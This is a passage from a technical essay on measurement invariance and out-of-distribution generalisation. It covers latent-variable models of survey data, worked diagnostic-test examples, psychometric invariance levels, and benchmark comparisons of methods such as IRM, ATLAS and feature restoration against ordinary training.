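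The first latent variable mainly affects answers to questions about economic hardship. The second affects age and marital status. The third, which Garg and colleagues call cultural conservatism, affects answers to questions about work ethic, men's claim to jobs and religion. The model was fitted without using the survey's grouping of questions by topic. The first and third variables resemble the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map, a well-known chart of cultural differences between countries. Western countries score low on both, and Venezuela, surveyed during its economic crisis, scores highest on hardship. This agreement makes the latent variables plausible, but there is no ground truth to compare them with.

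These groupings also appeared when the model allowed every country to differ in every mechanism, so they do not depend on the assumption of sparse shifts. The fitted causal graph places hardship first, demographics second and conservatism last, with strong effects of hardship and demographics on conservatism, but Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the graph would be arbitrary without the sparsity assumptions.

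The support for those assumptions is modest. The inferred shifts were only mildly sparse, and many had small effects. Garg and colleagues conclude that the effective sparsity is higher than the indicators suggest, but we would also expect many small differences between countries if shifts were dense.

All the fitted versions share their loadings and intercepts across countries, so none of them could reveal that a question works differently somewhere.

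### A survey with known interventions

Garg and colleagues had a language model write survey answers so that they could check their results against known opinions. The model expanded the demographic data of real American respondents into detailed profiles, changed each profile's opinion on one topic along with any beliefs that follow from it, and then answered 27 questions in character. The topics were party, regulation, trade, immigration and poverty. There were eleven domains of 1,000 responses each, with one domain left unchanged and two for each topic, one in each direction. In the pro-trade domain, for example, 85% of the profiles favoured trade and 15% opposed it.

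The model received each answer and its domain, but not what had changed in that domain. It found one latent variable for each topic, although the variables for regulation and immigration also contained information about party. It correctly found that views on regulation strongly affect views on poverty and that views on trade are mostly unrelated to views on the other topics.

The position of party in the fitted order is less convincing. In the generated answers, changing someone's party changed their views on regulation, but the fitted order puts regulation before party, so the model cannot represent an effect of party on regulation. Garg and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the leaked information, and still conclude that the model correctly recovers the latent variables and their causal structure. It would be more accurate to say that the model partly recovers them. The conditions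 were also favourable, since the same language model answered the same questions in every domain and each change had a single target.

### The missing test on a new country

Garg and colleagues report no prediction for a domain left out of the fit, in the main text or the appendices. One could test their model this way by fitting it to all countries but one, keeping the loadings, intercepts and noise fixed, and estimating the remaining country's 26 latent probabilities from a few hundred of its respondents. The model would then predict the answers of that country's other respondents. Comparing these predictions with those of a model fitted only to the few hundred respondents would show whether sharing the measurement model improves prediction. Comparing them with those of a model that lets some loadings or intercepts differ in that country would show whether the measurement is the same there.

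## What happens when the measurement itself changes

The earlier corrections for clinic B relied on the test working the same way there as in clinic A. Suppose its specificity in clinic B is 0.7 instead of 0.8, perhaps because many patients there have another condition that also triggers the test. Of 1,000 patients, 100 are ill. The test is positive for 90 of them and for 270 of the 900 healthy patients, so 36% of all results are positive.

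A model that keeps clinic A's sensitivity and specificity solves 0.2 + 0.7π = 0.36 and infers a prevalence of 0.23, although the true value is 0.10. It then estimates that a patient with a positive test has a 57% chance of having the disease, when the true chance is 90/360, or 25%.

Re-estimating the prevalence made this prediction worse. If the clinic had taken the correct 10% from a published source and kept the old error rates, it would have predicted 33%. Data from more patients would not help, because the estimated prevalence would converge to 23%. The model also fits perfectly, because every share of positive results between 20% and 90% corresponds to some prevalence.

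### Using three tests to find the error

Three tests can reveal the problem if their results are independent given the patient's condition. Three tests have eight possible patterns of results, whose shares sum to one, so each clinic supplies seven proportions, 14 in total. A shared model has only eight parameters: three sensitivities, three specificities and two prevalences. Two tests would give six proportions for six parameters, with none left over to check the model.

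Suppose all three tests have a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 in clinic A, and only the first test's specificity drops to 0.7 in clinic B. Using clinic A's error rates, the estimated prevalence in clinic B is then 0.23 from the first test and 0.10 from the other two. If those error rates are known, this difference is nearly five standard errors with 1,000 patients, but about one and a half with 100.

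If all three specificities drop to 0.7, the tests all give the same wrong prevalence estimate, 0.23. The error is still detectable from the combinations of results, because the shared model predicts that 17% of patients will test positive on all three tests, but only about 10% do.

All this depends on the independence assumption. If one other condition triggers all three tests, the false positives tend to occur in the same patients, and the model may count those patients as ill.

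### Levels of measurement invariance

Psychometricians have long checked questionnaires in this way. In 1993 William Meredith gave the general definition of measurement invariance, an unchanged p(x|z). In the linear factor model, x_j = ν_j + λ_j z + ε_j, this requirement breaks down into levels:

| Level | What is the same in every group | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions depend on which latent variables | Only the general structure |
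| Metric | Also the loadings λ_j | Variances of latent variables and relations between them |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts ν_j | Averages of latent variables |
| Strict | Also the noise variances | Averages and variances of the answers, as reflections of z alone |

With normally distributed noise, strict invariance is the same as Meredith's definition. Reusing p(x|z) in a new domain requires strict invariance, although many comparisons between groups need less.

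Researchers usually test the levels in order. They first fit a model with the same structure but separate parameters in each group, then require equal loadings, then equal intercepts, and check at each step whether the fit becomes significantly worse. With six questions, one latent variable and two countries, there are 21 variances and covariances per country, or 42 in total. The model with separate loadings has 24 free parameters, and the model with equal loadings has 19. If the loadings really are equal, the usual test statistic for comparing the two models averages about 5 and exceeds 11.1 in only 5% of samples.

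The difference is five parameters rather than six because the unit of z is arbitrary. If every loading were twice as large in one country, the answers would look the same as if z had twice the standard deviation there. Similarly, if people in one country were afraid to criticise the government, and this raised each intercept in proportion to the question's loading, the answers would look the same as if people there trusted the government more. The tests can therefore detect that some questions have changed relative to others, but not that every loading has been multiplied by the same factor or that every intercept has shifted in proportion to its question's loading.

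### Partial invariance and anchor items

When only some questions change, researchers can give those questions separate parameters in each group and keep the rest equal. This is called *partial invariance*, and the questions with equal parameters are *anchor items*. The earlier analysis of SAT scores used the critical-reading test as its anchor.

The choice of anchors can determine the result. Suppose three questions about trust in government all have intercept 3 and loading 0.5 in one country, where z averages 0. In a second country, the average answers are 3.5, 3.5 and 4. If the first two questions are the anchors, z averages 1 there and the third question's intercept has risen to 3.5. If the third question is the anchor, z averages 2 and the intercepts of the other two have dropped to 2.5. The two accounts fit the data equally well. Most analysts would prefer the first because only one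 intercept changes, which is a sparsity assumption like those discussed earlier. That assumption would be wrong if, for example, the same translator had mistranslated the first two questions.

A single anchor also can't be tested, because it only sets the scale of z. Adding a second anchor at least makes it possible to find that the two are inconsistent.

### Why good fit is not enough

A model can pass these tests and still have the wrong latent variables. *Improving measurement-invariance assessments* (2016) points out that a model with one latent variable can sometimes perfectly fit data generated by three latent variables. It also criticises researchers for testing whether loadings are equal when the configural model does not fit.

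Its example is a survey of working conditions with 648 respondents in Great Britain and 823 in the United States. An earlier analysis had explained twelve questions by three latent variables: the job's context, its content and the work environment. The misfit statistic was 399.6, whereas a correct model would give about 102, with a standard deviation of 14. The earlier analysis still accepted the model because the fit looked adequate by a less strict measure. By one such measure, the root mean square error of approximation, the misfit is about 0.06, and many researchers accept values up to 0.08.

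The critique then added the respondents' sex and age. If these affect the answers only through the three latent variables, six effects in each country should explain all 24 covariances between sex or age and the questions. They did not, and the misfit rose by 232 for 36 additional constraints. One possible reason is that men and women with the same latent values answer some questions differently, for example the one about hard physical work. That would violate invariance within each country. Another possible reason is that the answers depend on more than three latent variables.

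With a large enough survey, almost any simple model will show a statistically significant misfit, so the critique goes too far if it means that every such misfit makes a model useless. For prediction, it is more informative to measure how much error the misfit causes in the predicted answers. But a model that cannot explain how its questions relate to sex and age is a poor basis for predicting answers in a country with a different workforce.

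Even a correct finding of invariance applies only to the domains in the data, as in the earlier example of five hospitals with one make of scanner. If 45% of all hospitals measured differently, a random sample of five would still have a 5% chance of including none of them. If only 5% measured differently, the sample would need 59 hospitals to reduce the chance of missing them all to 5%. Data from the new hospital are therefore more useful than further tests on the old ones, provided that the new hospital takes enough different measurements for its data to be able to contradict the shared model.

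### Comparing values across countries

The World Values Survey, to which Garg and colleagues fitted their shared model, is a hard case. Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel condense its answers into indexes, including the index of *emancipative values*, which combines twelve questions on topics such as gender equality, abortion and freedom of speech. Alemán and Woods (2016), in *Value Orientations From the World Values Survey*, tested whether such indexes measure the same thing in different countries and concluded that they are not comparable across the survey's full range of countries. Sokolov (2018), in *The Index of Emancipative Values*, reached a similar conclusion about the emancipative values index.

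Welzel and Inglehart replied in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* (2016), and again with colleagues in *Non-invariance? An Overstated Problem With Misconceived Causes* (2021). One of their arguments is that an index can be a combination of its parts rather than a hidden cause of them. A cost-of-living index, for example, combines rent and food prices, which need not rise together. If emancipative values are an index of this kind, a test that assumes a common cause is the wrong test. But this defence does not help a model like that of Garg and colleagues, because the p(x|z) it shares across domains requires latent variables that cause the answers.

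They also argue that the country averages are valid because the averages correlate closely with external facts, such as how democratic a country is. This is some evidence that the indexes measure something real, but it does not rule out substantial bias. Suppose the true averages have a standard deviation of 1 across countries and a correlation of 0.8 with democracy. Adding an unrelated bias with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each country's score would lower the correlation only to 0.72, but about one country in twenty would be off by a point or more.

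Bias can even strengthen the correlation. If the true correlation is 0.5 and people in less democratic countries hide their liberal opinions, a bias of the same size that rises in step with democracy would increase the observed correlation to 0.76.

Their argument about answer scales is stronger. Answers cannot go beyond the ends of the scale, so they vary less in countries where most people are near one end. This alone can make a test reject invariance. Suppose that in every country z has variance 1 and the probability of a "yes" is Φ(z), the cumulative normal curve. In a country where z averages 0, the straight line that best predicts the answer from z has a slope of 0.28. Where z averages 2, the slope is 0.10, because most people say "yes". The question works identically in both countries and satisfies Meredith's definition, but its loadings in a linear factor model are very different.

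Some of the reported failures may therefore come from fitting straight lines to bounded answers. An item response model avoids this error because it uses a curve, so any failures that remain under such a model need another explanation. The problem with straight lines does not show that invariance is unimportant.

How much a change in measurement matters depends on the use. A rough ranking of countries can still be correct under moderate bias if the true differences are large. Bias matters much more when predicting how people in a new country will answer particular questions, because an error in a question's intercept goes directly into the prediction.

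### Personality tests for language models

In *Position* (2026, first posted in 2025), Sühr, Dorner and colleagues apply Meredith's definition to language models that take human personality tests. They argue that the scores do not measure human personality traits unless the test works the same way for models as for people. Average scores are weak evidence that it does. Some questions are scored in reverse, so a model that always gives the same answer on a five-point scale can have a human-looking average.

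Researchers gave a 60-question personality test to GPT-4, a model from 2023, 100 times. A question about being inventive had a loading on open-mindedness of 0.60 for people and 0.25 for GPT-4, so the trait explained 36% of the variation in people's answers and about 6% in GPT-4's. The researchers had to drop 18 questions because GPT-4's answer to each one never varied.

This comparison is less conclusive than it looks, because the loadings are standardised and so depend on how much the trait varies as well as on how the question works. If the variance in open-mindedness between runs of GPT-4 were only 12% of the variance between people, the loading would drop from 0.60 to 0.25 even with an identical measurement model. Repeated runs of one model may well vary less than 470 different people. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating one model as a population is disputable, and report that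 other ways of creating variation, such as assigning personas, also failed to show invariance. Anyone who interprets the scores as human traits still bears the burden of proof.

### Shared and domain-specific loadings

If some measurements differ between domains, a model can share only the others. Gu, Liao and Cai (2026), in *Unveiling Invariant and Transferable Latent Factors Across Heterogeneous Environments via ATLAS*, do this for medical records, where hospitals may code the same condition differently and coding systems change over time. In their model, the observations in domain e are

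x = B f + A^e h + noise.

The factors f have the same loadings B in every domain, while the factors h have domain-specific loadings A^e. The distributions of both f and h may change across domains.

A simplified version of one of their illustrations, without noise, shows how the method separates f from h. Two hospitals record three variables:

| | x_1 | x_2 | x_3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | f + 0.5h | 0.9h | 0 |
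| Hospital 2 | f + 0.5h | 0 | 0.9h |

The records of hospital 1 lie in the plane x_3 = 0, and those of hospital 2 in the plane x_2 = 0. The planes meet along the x_1 axis, which is the direction of the shared loadings, but x_1 still contains h. If f and h are uncorrelated, regressing x_1 on x_2 in hospital 1 removes h and leaves f = x_1 − 0.56x_2. In hospital 2, the formula is f = x_1 − 0.56x_3. Gu and colleagues prove that, in general, no single linear formula recovers the shared factors in every domain, even though their loadings are the same everywhere.

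The method assumes that the loadings of the different domains have only the shared factors' directions in common, and that f and h are uncorrelated within each domain. Under these assumptions, noiseless data determine f up to a linear transformation that is the same in all domains. Two domains can be enough for any number of factors, far fewer than the nonlinear theorems discussed earlier require. But the method separates only the two groups of factors, not the individual factors within each group. Gu and colleagues prove that the assumptions are necessary for this result and note that observational data alone cannot refute them.

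The data determine h only up to a linear transformation, which can differ between domains. If h contains inflammation and pain, the method may find one mixture of the two in hospital 1 and another in hospital 2. A prediction rule fitted to one mixture would not be valid for the other.

ATLAS solves this with *auxiliary labels*, additional measurements that, much like anchor items, respond to the relevant factors in the same way everywhere. The records can then differ between hospitals, but the auxiliary labels must satisfy the invariance assumption instead. There must also be at least as many auxiliary labels as relevant factors of either kind.

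In a new domain without auxiliary labels, ATLAS uses only the shared factors. Gu and colleagues prove that this is the best choice in the worst case, when the domain-specific factors could have been mixed in any way.

They also bound the error in the estimated prediction signal. When the factors have strong effects on many observed variables, the error is of the order

√(s/N_y) + √(max(k_h, k_f/E)/(q n_z)) + k/n_z + 1/√d + √(k/n_x),

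apart from logarithmic factors. Here s is the number of factors that matter for the label, k_f and k_h are the numbers of shared and domain-specific factors, and k is their sum. N_y is the total number of labelled examples. Each of E domains has n_z examples with q auxiliary labels, and every domain has n_x unlabelled examples of d variables.

Only the first term depends on the scarce labels, and it grows with the number of relevant factors rather than with d. The 1/√d term comes from noise in the records. With 1,024 variables it is about 0.03, and adding patients does not reduce it.

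In simulations with three training domains, eight shared factors and eight domain-specific ones, ATLAS predicted nearly as well in three new domains as a method given the true relevant factors. The simulated data satisfied the model's assumptions.

The test on real data used the records of 8,095 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. The task was to predict, at least 360 days ahead, whether the disease would be moderately or highly active. The domains were time periods, with 2009–2018 for training and 2019, 2020 and 2021 for testing. Only 904 visits had a label from manual review, but 174,532 had auxiliary labels that a language model extracted from doctors' notes. The table gives the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen active case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen inactive one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

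| Method | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on all 3,539 variables | 0.473 | 0.573 | 0.445 | 0.497 |
| Factors from pooled data | 0.495 | 0.522 | 0.459 | 0.492 |
| Shared factors only | 0.575 | 0.541 | 0.682 | 0.600 |
| Auxiliary labels, no separation of shared factors | 0.612 | 0.574 | 0.649 | 0.612 |
| Full ATLAS | 0.601 | 0.554 | 0.736 | 0.630 |

The factors that ATLAS extracts transferred better on average than those from pooled data, which did no better than guessing. The evidence that separating the shared factors first helps is much weaker. The version without this step did better in 2019 and 2020, and the full method has a higher average only because of its 2021 result. If a test year had 150 labelled visits, half of them active cases, the standard error of each AUC would be about 0.05, which is larger than most of the differences between the last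 three rows. Even the best average is too low for decisions about individual patients.

### When only the instrument changes

*Source-Free Adaptation to Measurement Shift via Bottom-Up Feature Restoration* (Eastwood, Mason and colleagues, 2021) reverses the assumption behind the shared measurement model. In *measurement shift*, as the paper defines it, the underlying objects stay the same and the instrument changes, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner. One should then keep the latent distribution and re-estimate the measurement.

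The two assumptions can lead to very different conclusions from the same data. Here are three explanations for 36% positive results in clinic B:

| Explanation | Prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity | Chance of disease after a positive test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the patients differ from clinic A | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Only the test's sensitivity differs | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
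| The truth in the example | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.25 |

A change in the clinic's patients, its test or both would fit the results of a single test perfectly. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing what changed or obtaining more measurements.

Eastwood and colleagues divide a trained network into a feature extractor, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a classifier, which turns these features into a label. Their method, *feature restoration*, has three steps:

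1. After training, store a histogram of each feature and of each of the classifier's raw outputs.
2. At the new hospital, keep the classifier fixed and adjust the feature extractor on unlabelled images until the new histograms match the stored ones.
3. Adjust the early layers of the network first, and later layers only afterwards.

The last step is based on the idea that a blurrier or brighter image mainly requires new ways of detecting edges and colours. Once the early layers have adapted, the later ones may need little change. The hospital does not need the original training images, which may be confidential.

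They tested the method on handwritten characters, on photographs of objects, and on microscope slides of tissue from different hospitals. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the best competing method that also adapts without the original data:

| Test | Original domain | New domain, no adaptation | Best competing method | Feature restoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters, average of all changes | 89.4 | 29.5 | 80.0 | 86.1 |
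| Characters, most severe changes | 89.4 | 3.8 | 55.1 | 84.6 |
| Objects, 10 classes | 95.3 | 57.8 | 86.6 | 89.4 |
| Objects, 100 classes | 76.4 | 36.4 | 67.0 | 68.5 |
| Tissue slides, four new hospitals | 99.3 | 55.8 | 90.6 | 89.7 |

Many of the competing methods adapt by making the network more confident in its own predictions. This works badly if most of those predictions are wrong, and it also makes the network overconfident. On the characters, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 4.7 percentage points for feature restoration and 19.7 for the most accurate competitor.

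The tests on characters and objects suit the method because the new images are altered versions of the same kinds of picture, which leaves the mix of classes unchanged. The slides are a more realistic test. A simple competing method did about as well as feature restoration when all the unlabelled slides were available, but with only five slides per class, feature restoration reached 84.5%, about two points more than its competitors.

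If the share of tumours differs between hospitals, matching the histograms can do harm for the same reason that matching a representation's overall distribution across the two clinics can. Eastwood and colleagues also note that matching each feature separately does not guarantee that the combinations of features match, and that they chose the method's settings using labelled data from the new domain, which a real user would rarely have.

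Adaptation without labels can also perform worse than no adaptation. *In Search for a Generalizable Method for Source Free Domain Adaptation* found this for some existing methods when it tested them on naturally occurring shifts in recordings of animal sounds.

### Learning how domains alter an image

Feature restoration needs images from the new domain. In *Model-Based Domain Generalization*, Robey, Pappas and Hassani (2021) try to prepare for a new instrument without any. They assume that each domain turns an underlying image x into an observed image G(x, e), where e describes the domain's lighting, colours or staining. Only e changes between domains, while the function G stays the same, so all domains share one model of how instruments differ.

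They first train a network to translate images between the training domains, which gives an approximation of G. They then train a classifier f with an additional requirement: on average, its predictions for an image and for a translated version may differ by at most a small margin γ. If they differ by more, training increases the weight on this requirement, and if they differ by less, it reduces the weight. The ideal version of the requirement is

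f(x) = f(G(x, e)) for every image and every domain.

Under this condition the classifier has the same error in every domain, so minimising the error in one domain also minimises the worst-case error. Robey and colleagues prove that their procedure comes close to this ideal solution if γ is small, the network is flexible enough and there are enough data. They also assume that the transformation preserves the relation between an image and its label. They do not prove that translations learned from a few hospitals resemble the changes that the next hospital's scanner introduces, and they acknowledge that the learned translations cannot cover every unseen domain.

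They report improvements of up to 30 percentage points over earlier methods on benchmarks that include tissue slides and the coloured digits. The digits violate the method's assumptions because the label affects the colour, so success on them is not evidence that the theory explains the gains.

The requirement can also be too strict if an instrument loses information. Suppose a new scanner clearly shows a small tumour that an old scanner cannot show. Images with and without the tumour then become identical when translated from the new scanner to the old one. Because the classifier must give each image the same prediction as its translation, it must give both original images the same prediction, and so ignore the tumour even on the new scanner.

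## Benchmark tests against ordinary training

Robey and colleagues report gains of up to 30 percentage points over earlier methods. Ordinary training is harder to outperform when it gets the same network, data and amount of tuning. Since 2020, researchers have made this comparison for images, text, graphs and sensor readings. On most benchmarks, methods that search for invariance did no better than ordinary training. The clearest exceptions are tests whose designers reversed an unstable feature in the new domain.

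### Leaving out one domain at a time

In a *leave-one-domain-out* test, researchers train on all domains but one and measure accuracy on the remaining one. They do this for each domain and average the results. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a test suite called DomainBed around this design. The 2021 version has seven image collections and 14 algorithms, including IRM and ordinary training. For each algorithm and test domain, they tried 20 random combinations of settings. They ran the whole study three times, training 58,000 models in total.

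No algorithm beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average, and none of the improvements was statistically significant. Ordinary training also averaged 81.9% on four of the collections, against 81.6% for the best published competitor on each. This comparison is less fair than the first because some of the earlier papers used smaller networks.

WILDS, another benchmark from 2021, uses ten datasets from real applications, such as satellite images and tissue slides. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), it showed that even methods that excel on artificial tests still have large performance gaps between old and new domains. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) note in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* that IRM and several other methods had no consistent advantage over ordinary training on WILDS.

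DomainBed provides little evidence about shared measurement models. None of its 14 algorithms fits a p(x|z), and the design sets aside no unlabelled data from the new domain for re-estimating a latent distribution. C-DANN, the algorithm closest to measurement invariance, is designed to give the features of each class the same distribution in every domain. In the first version of the study, from 2020, it averaged 66.1%, against 67.0% for ordinary training. The published version also quotes a score of 97.2% on rotated digits for DIVA, a variational autoencoder, against 98.0% for ordinary training. The DIVA score comes from DIVA's own paper, so differences in set-up could explain the gap.

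### How the validation data change the ranking

Researchers must choose settings for every method, such as the weight λ of the IRM penalty. They usually try several values and keep the one with the highest accuracy on *validation data*, examples held back from training. For a new domain, it is unclear where these examples should come from.

The coloured digits show why the choice of validation data matters. On validation data from the training domains, a network that uses colour reaches about 85% accuracy, while one that uses only shape reaches at most 75%. These data therefore favour a weak penalty, which makes IRM behave like ordinary training. Validation data from the test domain, where colour usually predicts the wrong label, favour a strong penalty.

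A compromise is to hold out one training domain at a time for validation. This assumes that the training and test domains all come from the same population of domains. It also suits IRM badly when there are only three domains, as with the coloured digits, because reserving one for testing and another for validation leaves each network a single domain to train on, and IRM needs at least two to compare.

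Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried all three options. The table gives accuracy in per cent from the 2020 version, with the average of the other six collections calculated from their results:

| Source of validation data | Coloured digits, ordinary training | Coloured digits, IRM | Other collections, ordinary training | Other collections, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training domains | 52.0 | 51.8 | 69.5 | 68.4 |
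| One held-out training domain at a time | 34.2 | 36.3 | 68.7 | 67.3 |
| Test domain | 58.5 | 70.2 | 70.7 | 69.0 |

With validation data from the test domain, IRM averaged 69.2% over all seven collections, against 68.9% for ordinary training. That lead comes entirely from the coloured digits. On the other six collections, ordinary training was ahead whichever validation data were used.

Ordinary training averages 52% here, much better than the 17.1% that Arjovsky and colleagues reported, because each of the three domains serves as the test domain once. In two of the three tests, the training data include the domain with the reversed colours. Colour then agrees with the label only about half the time in the training data, so a model gains little by relying on it. Scores near 73% on those two tests and near 10% on the third would give the 52% average.

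C-DANN reached 62.0% on the coloured digits when validation data came from the test domain, better than ordinary training but well below IRM. Arjovsky and colleagues had conceded that matching features within each class could in principle do as well as IRM on these digits. It did not in this experiment, though 20 random settings may be too few for a method that trains two competing networks.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz include results with settings chosen on the test domain to see how much better choices could help, but they do not consider this a valid way to compare methods. They allow only one evaluation on the test domain per combination of settings. They argue that a domain generalisation algorithm is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. This seems right, since any such rule contains an assumption about how the new domain differs from the old ones, and that assumption can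 matter more than the algorithm.

### Sensors and graphs

The largest recent comparison, by Napoli and Borin, reached much the same result for activity recognition with phones. They trained four kinds of network in 410,400 runs, holding out one of six datasets or one of four positions on the body. They chose all settings using data from people in the training domains who were left out of training.

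None of twelve alternative training objectives was significantly better than ordinary training on a new dataset, and several were significantly worse. For a new position, none differed significantly from ordinary training. The best alternative on new datasets gained 0.8 points, and it was a form of ordinary training that averages the network's parameters over time. The twelve did not include IRM, but they did include VREx, which has a similar aim and penalises differences between the errors in different domains. Averaged over all the settings tried, VREx lowered accuracy on new datasets by 7 points.

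Changing the network helped more. The best combination for new datasets added a component that adjusts the network's filters to each input, and raised average accuracy from 67.6% to 70.5%. For new positions, the best combination also included pretraining on unlabelled data and raised accuracy from 47.6% to 52.5%. These gains somewhat overstate the benefit, because they come from the best of 260 combinations ranked by accuracy in the test domains.

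Validation again limited the gains. The ten best combinations of a changed objective, network and pretraining gained 2.3 points over ordinary training on new datasets and 2.0 on new positions. If Napoli and Borin had used test labels to choose which saved state of each network to keep, the gains would have been 4.3 and 7.6 points. Part of that difference is luck, because they would have been picking the best of 100 saved states.

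Napoli and Borin also describe HAROOD, a 2025 benchmark for a wider range of body sensors, in which results depended heavily on the choice of network. Niv and Rabin (2025), in *Exploring Graph-Transformer Out-of-Distribution Generalization Abilities*, found the same for graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by links. They compared networks in which each node exchanges information only with its neighbours with *graph transformers*, in which each node can use information from every other node. Their tests included sentences of a new length, digits in new colours and artificial graphs of a new size.

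Hybrids of the two designs generally did best. With ordinary training alone, they generalised better than the older design did with algorithms that match feature distributions across domains. This shows that the choice of network can matter more than the training method, though the training methods may still help. The tests assume that p(y|x) stays the same while the graphs change, so they don't include a feature whose relation to the label reverses, as colour does in the original coloured digits.

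None of these sensor and graph experiments tests a shared measurement model. Napoli and Borin do not study generative models or adaptation to the new domain. Their test domains also contain equal numbers of examples of each activity, which removes one of the shifts that re-estimating a latent distribution is meant to correct.

### Whether the benchmarks contain harmful features

One response to these results is to blame the benchmarks. On many of them, networks with higher accuracy in the old domains also have higher accuracy in the new one. After a suitable change of scale, the two accuracies fall close to a straight line, a pattern known as *accuracy on the line*. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that benchmarks with this pattern are unsuitable for testing whether a method avoids harmful unstable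 features.

Suppose a network goes by colour for a share r of the digits and by shape for the rest. Shape is right 75% of the time everywhere, and colour is right 85% of the time in the old domains and 10% in the new one. The network's accuracy is then

0.75 + 0.10r in the old domains and 0.75 − 0.65r in the new one.

Networks that use colour more are more accurate in the old domains and less accurate in the new one, so the line slopes down. If colour is right 80% of the time in the new domain, the second formula becomes 0.75 + 0.05r and the line slopes up. The relation between colour and label has still changed, but using colour now helps in both the old and new domains, so a method that discards it can only lose accuracy. An earlier paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen et al.), gives the general condition for the line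 to slope down, which is that the unstable relation must reverse or become sufficiently weak. In this example, colour has to be right less than 75% of the time.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a network that learned to recognise collapsed lungs partly from chest tubes, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis. Testing it on untreated patients would expose this mistake, but testing it at a second hospital whose X-rays also show treated patients would not, because the tubes would be informative there too. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues checked datasets from DomainBed and WILDS and found "accuracy on the line" in most of them, meaning that models with higher accuracy on the training domains also tended to have higher accuracy on the new ones.

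However, the line can slope upward even when a benchmark contains a harmful feature, because the slope also depends on which networks are compared. Suppose every network relies on colour for 30% of the digits, and the networks differ only in how well they read shapes, from 60% to 75% correct. If colour is right 10% of the time in the new domain, accuracy rises from 67.5% to 78% in the old domains and from 45% to 55.5% in the new one. The line slopes up even though relying on colour lowers each network's accuracy in the new domain by 15 to 20 points.

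Real collections of networks may hide harmful features in this way. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) reports downward slopes on tissue slides from WILDS and on four of five other datasets, although an earlier large study had never found one. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked inside the test sets. They trained between 710 and 4,200 networks per dataset and searched for groups of test examples on which the networks that were better in the old domains did worse. A correlation of −0.3 or below counted as a success:

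| Test domain | Test examples | Largest group with a downward slope |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 |
| Online comments about other demographic groups | 52,823 | 25,000 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 |
| Photographs from another collection (VLCS) | 2,656 | 800 |
| Wildlife at a new camera | 6,122 | 1,500 |
| Sketches (PACS) | 3,929 | 250 |

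For the X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over the whole test set and −0.60 in the selected group.

Because a search for negative correlations might find them by chance, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues used different networks for the search and the final check. Random groups of the same size had strongly positive correlations, and the examples that networks most often got wrong had weak ones. Mislabelled examples could still explain the small groups, such as the 250 sketches, because a better network will disagree with a wrong label more often. They are unlikely to explain a group containing three quarters of the X-rays. A harmful feature is one possible cause of a downward slope, but *Accuracy on the Wrong Line* (Sanyal et al., 2024) shows that noisy data combined with many irrelevant features can also produce one, and that more data may not remove it.

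Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues recommend prioritising benchmarks without accuracy on the line, and warn against averaging over datasets. This is good advice for testing whether a method can remove a harmful feature. But someone with an ordinary collection of domains also wants to know how often such features matter enough to justify the method, and that can't be estimated from a benchmark chosen because it contains one. DomainBed's average gives a rough indication for its seven image collections.

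### Text with a reversed shortcut

Grunenwald and colleagues provide a test with features that are certain to be harmful. They used three text datasets: Amazon book reviews (helpful or not), news articles (four topics) and film descriptions (thriller or romance). They added an unstable feature to each dataset in three ways:

- **Effect of the label:** inserted words agree with the label 70% of the time in one training domain and 90% in the other.
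- **Hidden common cause:** an unobserved variable influences both the label and the inserted words.
- **Selection:** the training domains contain mostly texts in which some property happens to agree with the label.

In the test domain, each relation was reversed. Both methods trained only a linear classifier on a fixed language model, so they differed only in the training objective. The table gives the percentage accuracy of ordinary training, then of IRM. The last column is calculated from these figures. It shows the share of new texts that would have to come from the reversed domain for IRM to be the better choice, if the rest resembled the training data.

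| Dataset and source of the unstable feature | Old domains | Reversed domain | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book reviews, effect of the label | 81.4 / 75.8 | 11.7 / 67.2 | 9% |
| Book reviews, common cause | 86.9 / 83.3 | 50.1 / 63.8 | 21% |
| Book reviews, selection | 84.3 / 78.8 | 54.4 / 72.1 | 24% |
| News, effect of the label | 81.0 / 76.9 | 41.7 / 79.8 | 10% |
| News, common cause | 86.2 / 74.5 | 24.4 / 69.9 | 20% |
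| News, selection | 92.6 / 88.1 | 75.6 / 83.6 | 36% |
| Films, effect of the label | 81.2 / 79.0 | 14.7 / 72.8 | 4% |
| Films, common cause | 74.0 / 71.8 | 62.2 / 69.1 | 24% |
| Films, selection | 79.4 / 71.6 | 20.9 / 70.1 | 14% |

IRM outperformed ordinary training in all nine tests on the reversed domain but did worse in all nine on the training domains. Anyone choosing between the two methods using validation data from those domains would have picked ordinary training every time.

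Two further experiments used less artificial features. One used short biographies to distinguish a typically male profession from a typically female one. The person's gender matched the profession's stereotype in 99% of biographies in one training domain, 80% in the other, and none in the test. Across ten pairs of professions, average accuracy was 43.4% with ordinary training and 78.8% with IRM. IRM helped most when the professions were similar, such as professor and psychologist, because the text then contained fewer clues besides gender for ordinary training to use.

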